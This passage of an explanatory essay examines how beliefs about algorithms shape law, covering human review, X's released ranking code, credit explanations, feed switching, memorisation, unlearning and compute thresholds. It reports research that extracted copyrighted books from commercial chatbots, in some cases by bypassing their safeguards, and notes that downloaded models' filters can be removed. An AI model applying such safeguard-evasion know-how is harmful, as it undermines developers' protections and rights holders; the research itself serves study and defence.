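An agency that planned to rely on human review would need evidence that it worked. Green suggests testing the review in the laboratory, first with laypeople, because such studies are quicker and can include more participants, and then with the officials who would do the job. After introducing the system, the agency would keep recording when officials overrode it and check for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan beforehand. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts,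 which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal's testing requirement would uncover problems like the one in the invented example before they affected anyone. The case for public approval is weaker. Green faults legislators for assuming without evidence that reviewers can catch errors, but offers little evidence that city councillors can recognise a bad algorithm. Councils can at least refuse a system that residents do not want, which requires no technical knowledge.

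### How far the belief is to blame

The four questions from the previous section have mixed answers for this belief. Policymakers have certainly expressed confidence in human review. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Allegheny County's human services department expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its screening tool because staff would use their own discretion.

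But the people who wrote Article 14 evidently did not expect reviewers to catch everything. They named automation bias and presented oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. Their assumption that making people aware of the bias would do much to reduce it is more doubtful. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on suppliers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that contribute to the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

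The belief is false as a general claim, though it holds for some systems and procedures. Some rules depend on it more than others. If legislators assumed instead that reviewers correct some errors and add others, Article 22 would still have a purpose, because people may want a human to consider their case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Article 14 would also make sense if regulators read "effectively" to mean that companies must show through tests that their review works. Walter (2023) recommended such tests while the Act was still a proposal, and argued against relying on human oversight that fails them. The ruling in *Loomis* would be much harder to justify, because the court counted on judges to make up for the tool's flaws.

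It is harder to show that any of these rules failed because of the belief. Article 14 has been postponed and so is untested, and the EU's stated reasons for the delay were late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely", which lets an organisation escape the rule by adding a token reviewer. Drafters who understood automation bias could have left the same loophole. According to Green, some regulators working on new legislation stopped calling for restrictions of this kind after researchers pointed out the loophole.

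Human review also suits agencies that want to keep a controversial tool, whether or not they expect reviewers to catch its errors. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. The agency's interest in keeping the algorithm explains this at least as well as a mistaken belief in human review does. *Loomis* is the clearest case of a decision that rests on that belief, because the judges explained their reasoning, but Green does not show that Wisconsin's sentences became less accurate or less fair as a result.

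## The belief that an algorithm is a written rule

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so people can reasonably suppose that a feed or a credit score also comes from written rules that somebody could read. A third of the Searchlight respondents held a similar belief about how AI writes, and one of the Nordic and Baltic media specialists defined an algorithm as an "exact list of instructions". If an algorithm were only a set of written rules, its owner could publish them, point to the rule that decided a particular case, or stop applying them.

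European law contains a version of each demand. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic behind some automated decisions. Many of the systems these laws cover are only partly written by people. In a recommender like X's, staff write the scoring formula and choose the action weights, but training produces the model that predicts what each user will do.

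### What X published and what it kept

In March 2023 Twitter, soon to become X, released much of the code behind its main feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). To predict whether X would show a particular post to a particular user, a reader would need the formula, the action weights, the trained model, and the records about the user and the post that the model uses. The formula is the least informative of these, because most large platforms use a similar one. X has never released its users' records, and it has released the action weights and the model only in part.

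| Release | Action weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published in a separate file | Withheld |
| September 2025 | All set to zero in the code | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small version only |
| August 2026 | Published | Small version from May |

The code Twitter published in 2023 did not even include the action weights. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pointed out that staff change the weights often, so the company stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. He also explained that Twitter could not release the trained models or their training data without violating users' privacy. Even a company that wanted to be completely open would face this problem.

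Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 release, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, ignoring code that the live feed could no longer reach. They found 13 dead ends, where the code depends on a model, a list or a setting that X did not release. One was the set of 30 action weights. All of them are 0.0 in the published code, so the formula as published would give every post a score of zero. X substitutes the real values when the system runs.

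The parts of X's released code that an outsider can read in full tend to be the simplest. The release includes the complete rule for removing posts more than 48 hours old. For a reply from someone the viewer does not follow, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 twice, reducing it to 0.5625 of its original value, although X may use other numbers in practice. The model that produces the original score runs on a separate service, and the release contains only the instruction to call it.

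The treatment of paying subscribers shows how an influence on ranking can move out of the written code. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. But the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status and may have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. A reader who searched the 2025 code for a written boost would find none in use and could wrongly conclude that paying makes no difference.

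Even the written boost of 2023 was easy to misread. Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not double its audience. If a subscriber's post scores 0.25, doubling it to 0.50 moves it ahead of a post that scores 0.30 but not one that scores 0.60. The effect on reach depends on the other posts in each user's feed and on how people then respond, so only the company could measure it.

Old code can also mislead researchers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the release does not define, all in parts left over from 2023. The settings included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A researcher who did not check whether the live feed used this code might have accused X of something it had stopped doing.

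X has since moved more of the system into trained models. The 2025 code can attach 13 labels to each post, all generated by Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Some mark a post as spam or low quality, but the release contains neither the definitions nor the prompts that produce them. Another label gives the post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also record how many left- and right-leaning posts it has shown each viewer, and the release does not show what X does with those records.

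In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts people see on X, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new code ranks posts with a model based on Grok. In its notes on the May version, X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, leaving the model to learn relevance from what users do. That release included a small trained model that outsiders can run to see how the parts fit together, but its predictions may differ from those of the full model.

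Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a German media institute, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new version of the algorithm was less transparent than it appeared, because any political bias would now be in the model rather than the code. If the model had learned that anger keeps people on the site, it could favor angry posts without anyone writing a rule to do so. Wiedemann did not test this explanation of X's slant, but given how such models work, a search of the code could not rule it out.

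The releases were still useful. Before them, a researcher could suspect that paying for a subscription affected reach. Now Bekavac and Mayer can specify the data needed to find out, which are scores for matched posts with the author's subscription status switched on and off. Under the DSA, regulators can demand an explanation of a very large platform's recommender, and approved researchers can request data that is not public. Published code helps both groups work out what to ask for. It can also help establish responsibility, since American and European law protect platforms from some liability for what their users post but not, in Bekavac and Mayer's reading, for the platforms' own design decisions. None of this works if the published code differs from the code that runs, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

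### The duty to state main parameters

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe in their terms of service, in words that ordinary users can follow, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Platforms must also identify the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they do not have to publish code.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) suggests that people who ask for reasons assume a human train of thought behind the parameters, when a machine may have derived them from correlations that have no valid reason behind them. This is true of X's trained model, since nobody decided how much a user's taste for football should affect the predicted chance of a reply. But people did choose the action weights. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, somebody at the company can explain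 why, and the public may have good reason to ask.

The article does not make clear which of these a platform has to describe. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) criticized the draft law for leaving unclear what a "main parameter" was. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) repeated the objection of several legal scholars that a few vague sentences in the terms of service would hardly educate or empower anyone. *Towards transparent recommender systems* (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the auditors who check compliance have used different definitions of "main parameters", which makes platforms hard to compare.

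For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the British research company BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 finished, to discuss how public bodies should disclose their use of algorithms. Over about four weeks, the participants considered examples from parking, recruitment and policing, and designed their own notices. Most began with little idea of what an algorithm was. After the researchers gave them a definition, some offered supermarket self-checkouts as an example.

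The participants wanted public bodies to make every kind of information available, but did not expect to read it themselves unless something went wrong. They hoped journalists and researchers would read it for them. When BritainThinks ranked ten kinds of information by importance across all the examples, a description of the algorithm came first, its purpose second, a contact for questions third and technical details last. BritainThinks concluded that publication alone might slightly increase understanding and trust, and that signs or letters telling people about an algorithm would probably do more.

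The group was small and paid, and had spent weeks on a subject most people never think about. The researchers also did not measure whether disclosure changed anyone's trust in a real service. The participants' reasoning is more informative than the forecast. They valued published information much as people value a complaints procedure, which is worth having even if they never use it. On that view, if few people read the information, that does not show that disclosure has failed, as long as someone competent does.

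The case for blaming Article 27's weaknesses on a belief in written rules is not strong. The main evidence that its drafters held this belief is the article's own wording, which is not enough to establish it. The belief is also partly true of recommenders. A drafter who understood them perfectly would still want platforms to disclose what their systems aim for, which data they use and how much each user action counts. That drafter might have listed these things instead of relying on the phrase "main parameters", so a better theory could have produced a better article. But companies also regard ranking as a trade secret and have a reason to interpret any wording narrowly. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches involving its advertising archive, researchers' access to data and the misleading design of its paid checkmark, none of which concerned the ranking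 of posts.

### Explaining a single decision

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, so CK asked for it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

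An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself adequately. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

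The list describes something like a scorecard, so CK's result may have come from a rule that someone could print out. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, nevertheless held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a printout would not be enough. People have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The right exists so that people can challenge a decision, and they must understand it to do so.

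The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions one suitable method, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the bank in the earlier example lends only to applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 0.80, and each extra point of credit score adds 0.001 to the prediction. An applicant with a prediction of 0.77 needs another 0.03:

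0.03 ÷ 0.001 = 30 points

A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have approved her with a credit score 30 points higher. She can use this information without seeing the model's equation. Whether the model has four weights or four billion, a regulator can check the bank's statement by changing the score and running the software again, without having to find a written rule inside the model.

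Several changes might each have reversed the bank's decision, and the bank chooses which one to mention. If the model penalises women as well as low credit scores, the applicant might have received the loan had she been a man with the same score. Telling her, truthfully, that she needed 30 more points would hide this. A regulator therefore needs to be able to test changes that the company did not mention.

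Explanations in words are harder to check, and some are wrong. Wengeler and colleagues describe research published in 2024 in which TikTok explained a video recommendation with the words "You commented on similar videos", although the account had never commented on anything. Nothing guaranteed that the explanation described the calculation behind the recommendation. The information CK received seems to have had the same fault. These examples don't show how often explanations are false, but a law that requires an explanation should also provide a way to test it.

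Explanations from chatbots call for additional caution. If an employer asks a chatbot why it preferred a particular job applicant, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, with no readable record of its earlier calculation to consult. Some products display reasoning that the model wrote before it answered. That reasoning can influence the answer, but it may omit other influences. A convincing explanation can also do harm if it leads people to trust a wrong recommendation, as in some of the experiments Green cites.

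The Court of Justice evidently did not think that an algorithm is self-explanatory. Its phrase "principles actually applied" fits a scorecard better than a neural network, whose weights do not correspond to principles that anyone chose. But the right to an explanation would make sense even if judges assumed that no such principles existed, because companies could describe what would have changed a decision. The belief that an algorithm is a written rule also does little to explain CK's difficulties. More than five years passed between her victory in 2019 and the European ruling, and the obstacles were the company's claim to a trade secret and the city's refusal to enforce the judgment. The Court dealt with the trade secret claim by requiring companies to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

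An explanation would have shown CK whether the company had used the wrong data and given her something specific to dispute, though it might not have got her the phone contract.

### Switching off the ranking

Every feed uses an algorithm. A chronological feed sorts posts by time, which is a much better example of a written rule than the ranking it replaces. Article 38 of the DSA avoids implying that a feed can work without an algorithm. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling", and lets them choose what to use instead. According to Szymielewicz in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, in practice they offer chronological feeds or feeds of popular content.

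Another mistake is to think that switching off personalised ranking also removes its effects. The first large test seemed to suggest that there were few political effects to remove. During the 2020 US election, Guess and others worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The change greatly altered the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers reported in 2023 that it had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

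Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. Initially, 76% used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

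The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
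| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. This is a small change, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the ranking off moved people by 0.02, which could easily be chance. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

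The difference probably arises because the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and, among political posts, a larger share of conservative ones. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use will still be following the accounts they found through it.

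This explanation also fits the 2020 result, since the Facebook and Instagram users already had ranked feeds when the researchers switched them off. It is uncertain because the people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment may differ from those who had not. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education but could not rule out differences in personality. X's ranking could also have changed since 2023, and the results may not hold for other platforms.

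Reranking a feed is a more precise intervention than switching the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent study of X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts up or down the ranked feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed how people felt about the opposing side, which switching X's own algorithm on or off had not done. Legislators who want to reduce hostility may therefore achieve more by regulating what a ranking promotes than by letting people opt out of it. Such rules would raise the harder problem of who decides which posts count as hostile.

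Article 38 would be a poor rule if its only purpose were to protect people from political influence, because it leaves the ranked feed as the default and most people will already have used it by the time they find the alternative. A law that made the chronological feed the default for new accounts might do more, although the experiment did not include new users. But the article only requires platforms to offer a choice, and its drafters did not need to believe that this would change anyone's politics. The phrase "not based on profiling" suggests that they were at least partly concerned with how platforms use personal data.

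The choice itself has been disappointing. Szymielewicz, of the Polish campaign group Panoptykon, argues that the alternative feeds are so hard to find and so poor in quality that few people use them, and many who do soon switch back. Companies can then cite this low use as proof that people prefer the ranked feed. In April 2025 a group of organisations filed a complaint that Meta's alternatives were not easily accessible. Auditors confirmed that YouTube's settings change its recommendations, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises such audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

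A mistaken theory of algorithms explains little of this. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, and the ranked feed on X increased use among people who switched to it. In 2021, while the DSA was being negotiated, Panoptykon campaigned for a stronger rule, an amendment that would have forced the largest platforms to let users install recommender systems made by other companies. Legislators therefore had an alternative to treating a feed as something to switch on or off.

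Some people do want the choice. Almost a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already selected the chronological feed, which was available in a tab beside the ranked one. They were somewhat more likely than the others to use X for serious news (73% compared with 68%). The chronological feed suits that purpose because news organisations accounted for about 27% of its posts, compared with 11% in the ranked feed. People who use X to read the news have a good reason to switch, even if switching doesn't change their opinions.

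## The belief that a model stores its training data like a database

Almost half of the Searchlight respondents thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Unlike a database, a model does not generally contain every text it was trained on, and its developer generally cannot find a particular text in it and delete it. But some models do store some texts, and researchers have got some models to reproduce most of a novel almost word for word. AI companies sued by rights holders usually argue that a model only learns from its training data and stores none of it, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, a German news report on one such lawsuit.

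### Memorised passages

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in each text more probable. Mostly this works because many texts share the same patterns. But if one passage appears many times in the data, the weights can give nearly all the probability to its exact wording, which researchers call memorisation. No file inside the model holds the passage, and the software generates it one token at a time, like any other output.

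The chance that a model generates a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, so for a 50-token passage, a small change in each token's probability changes that chance greatly.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of all 50 in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | about one in a quadrillion |

A model does not repeatedly produce the same 50 tokens of a novel by luck. Its weights must hold most of the information needed to reconstruct the passage, unless the passage is one that anybody could continue, such as a list of numbers in order.

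In the usual test for memorisation, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a known training text and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* for which the test found no chance of an exact match but an 82% chance of a match within five small edits. The most likely version included the words "That was it I'd never understood before", which seem to lack only a full stop after "it".

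### How much models reproduce

The amount of text memorised varies enormously between books and between models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports results for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Larger models generally reproduced more, and Meta's Llama 2 models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. The versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 with 70 billion weights appeared to have memorised most of several books, and some in full. Some models reproduced well-known passages from books they may never have been trained on in full, because other documents quote those passages.

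Commercial products have safeguards meant to stop this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book each product had reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

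| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are extreme cases. The researchers mainly chose books that a Llama model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may behave differently.

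A low figure does not show that a model has memorised little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures only the text the researchers extracted, and the weights may hold more. The opposite mistake is to treat everything a model writes as copied. Lin finds traces of this view in publishers' rules for authors, such as a warning from SAGE that language models could "inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks". The warning is accurate, but Lin argues that uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments are more common failures, and an author who checks only for identical wording will miss them.

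### Why deletion is difficult

When a bank deletes a borrower's row from its records, any equation it has already fitted using that row to predict repayment stays the same. To remove the borrower's influence, the bank has to fit the equation again without the row, which takes a computer a moment.

For a large neural network, the calculation can take months. Training proceeds in steps, each using a small batch of data:

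new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the penalty fastest, so subtracting it lowers the penalty. The gradient depends on the current batch and the old weights. Leaving one document out of the tenth batch would therefore slightly change the weights after that step and the gradient at every later step. Because the document's effect is mixed into all the later updates, a developer can't simply subtract it.

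The surest remedy is to retrain the model from the beginning without the document. The new model has no trace of that copy, so the main check is whether the developer found all the others. The quoted passages in the study of 200 books suggest that parts of a novel may remain in reviews, essays and fan sites after the novel itself is removed from the training data. Developers can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data in advance. If they split it into 20 equal parts and train a separate model on each, a deletion request for one document means retraining only one of the 20. But each model then learns from less data, which tends to make the combined system less accurate.

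Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted text. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make that text less probable without damaging the rest of the model. Researchers can test the result by asking for the text or, if the model is small enough to retrain, by comparing it with one retrained without the text. A harder test is to try to recover the information. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found that the methods it tested mostly hid information instead of removing it. Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining.

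A filter blocks unwanted text before it reaches the user, without changing the model's weights. Testers check it by trying many prompts, including attempts to evade it. Filters are quick to install and can block text that the developer failed to find in the training data. But they work only while the company runs the system. In evidence to the English High Court about filters for explicit images, the computer scientist Hany Farid explained that anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

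Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn policymakers against treating the removal of information from a model's weights as interchangeable with its suppression in the model's outputs. Suppression may satisfy a person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating her address, but she needs removal if the company plans to publish the weights. Even removal has limits, because a model can combine the information that remains. A developer might delete every picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws him from a description of his costume.

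### Personal data in a model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company can apply this right to chat logs and user profiles much as it would to other records. Whether it also covers a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data.

In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. Developers break text into tokens before training, and the weights record relationships between tokens, which the authority said do not identify anyone. It did not think known methods of extracting training data changed this, partly because they could take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people could exercise their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. It also thought a company could lawfully use a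 model even if the developer had broken data protection law in training it.

The argument about tokens is weak because it would apply equally to letters. No single letter identifies anyone, but letters can spell out a name and address. The argument about effort is better, since European law considers how hard it would be to identify a person. However, it depends on measurements that differ from model to model.

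The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious that December, when its Opinion 28/2024 declined to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. National authorities must assess this case by case. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, they can order remedies, including deletion of the model in serious cases.

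The Board's test addresses the right question, but neither it nor the experiments on books give a numerical threshold for "insignificant". A private person's address may appear in the training data perhaps once, so it is much less likely to be memorised than a famous novel that appears hundreds of times. But a single reproduced sentence can reveal where somebody lives, while it does a novelist little harm.

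### Song lyrics in Munich

Within a week of each other in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether models contain copies of their training data.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as translated in the law firm Taylor Wessing's comparison of several rulings, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA had obtained the lyrics without deceptive prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens in the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100%, which is what memorisation would produce. The court held that it did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works.

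OpenAI relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while compiling training data. But Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court did not extend the exception to training itself. In the court's view, lyrics that remained in the finished model no longer served any analysis.

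The lawyer Jakub Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception. Nobody at OpenAI intended to keep the lyrics, and a developer cannot predict exactly what a model will memorise. If every accidental trace is an infringing copy, the exception is of little use to anyone who trains a model. This is a serious objection to the legal result, but it does not challenge the factual finding, because an accidental copy is still a copy.

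The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but left OpenAI to deal with that difficulty. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences and retraining future versions as ways to comply. On the court's reasoning, a filter would solve only part of the problem, because the lyrics would still be in the weights.

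The same chamber, again with Elke Schwager presiding, ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 in a case over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Schwager reasoned that copyright could not disappear between training on a song and reproducing it recognisably. Suno replied that the judgment misrepresented how its technology works. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, noted that the ruling was not yet final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending. Because Schwager presided over both cases, the second ruling adds little independent support to the first.

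### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Getty had to drop its claim about the training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

The judgment, published by The National Archives, gives a careful account of the technology. One of the expert witnesses compared the size of a training dataset, about 220 terabytes, with that of the model's weights, 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger:

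220,000 gigabytes ÷ 3.44 gigabytes ≈ 64,000

The model therefore cannot contain all its training images, but it could still contain some, because models memorise some images more than others. One per cent of the weights file is about 34 megabytes, enough for more than 300 compressed pictures of 100 kilobytes each. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion could produce images nearly identical to some of its training images, and that the most likely cause was duplication in the data.

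Getty did not claim that this had happened to its own pictures. It argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved unlawful copying, whatever the weights contain. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. She concluded that Stable Diffusion's weights never had, and called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

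The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that a model reproduced lyrics almost intact, while the London court had no evidence that the model in its case had memorised any of the disputed works. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might satisfy Smith's definition. Her description of the weights is true of most of what a model learns, but it would be wrong as a general statement about AI models.

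In December 2025 Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A High Court judge thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If the court accepted Getty's interpretation, courts could decide such cases without asking what the weights contain.

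American courts have mostly not asked whether a model stores its training data. Ahmed and colleagues discuss two cases in which judges found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Courts can also focus on what a model outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

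### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes avoided the problem of unlearning by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The FTC obtained similar terms from the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022, over data about children, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition in its shops.

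Such an order makes sense even if the model contains no recognisable trace of anyone's photo. It is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had, much as a court might confiscate the proceeds of a fraud. It is also easier to check than unlearning, although an inspector still has to find every copy and every later model built from the first. The main objection is that deletion can be disproportionate. Everalbum's models did one job and depended on its customers' photos, but deleting a general-purpose language model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful would also destroy a great deal of lawful work. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide when deletion goes too far.

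### Which rules depend on the belief

In these cases, unlike many others, the decision-makers wrote down what they thought a model was, and none of them described it as a database. The Munich court did not decide how memorisation works, and its ruling would hold under any correct account of it because the ruling depends on the model's output. The FTC's orders do not depend on what the weights contain.

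The Hamburg paper is the clearest example of a legal position based on a mistaken general belief, though its mistake is the opposite of the database theory, namely that models store no personal data. If some models do hold recoverable personal data, the paper's conclusion that people have no rights against the model is wrong for those models. But the paper was not binding, the European Data Protection Board adopted a different approach within months, and there is no evidence that anyone lost protection in the meantime.

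The right to erasure fits models badly because the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before chatbots became common, when its drafters could reasonably think of personal data as records that a company can find and delete. Even with better technical knowledge, they would not have known how to delete an address from a language model, since researchers still have no efficient and reliable method.

Both sides in the copyright cases also have money at stake. GEMA wants AI companies to buy licences, which is easier to demand if their models contain songs. The companies would have to pay, so they have a reason to insist that a model only learns, even when their own engineers know it can memorise.

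## The belief that a model's risk is fixed and can be measured before release

Copyright and privacy disputes are about what a model has stored, while AI safety laws are mostly about what it can do. People use models as part of deployed systems, and a company or a user can make the same weights far more capable after release. The belief that each model has a single level of capability and danger, which its size indicates or a careful test will reveal before anyone uses it, is therefore only partly right, in that the weights stay the same during use. A regulator who held this belief could measure a model once and then leave it alone.

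### Counting the computation

Several laws sort models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training them. Developers count it in floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for many large language models:

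training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model was trained with less than two-thirds of that amount, but it would exceed the threshold if the developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

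Judging a model by its number of weights alone can be misleading. In two of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million weights took more computation to train than one with 3.8 billion (1.3 × 10^23 operations compared with 7.5 × 10^22), because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens.

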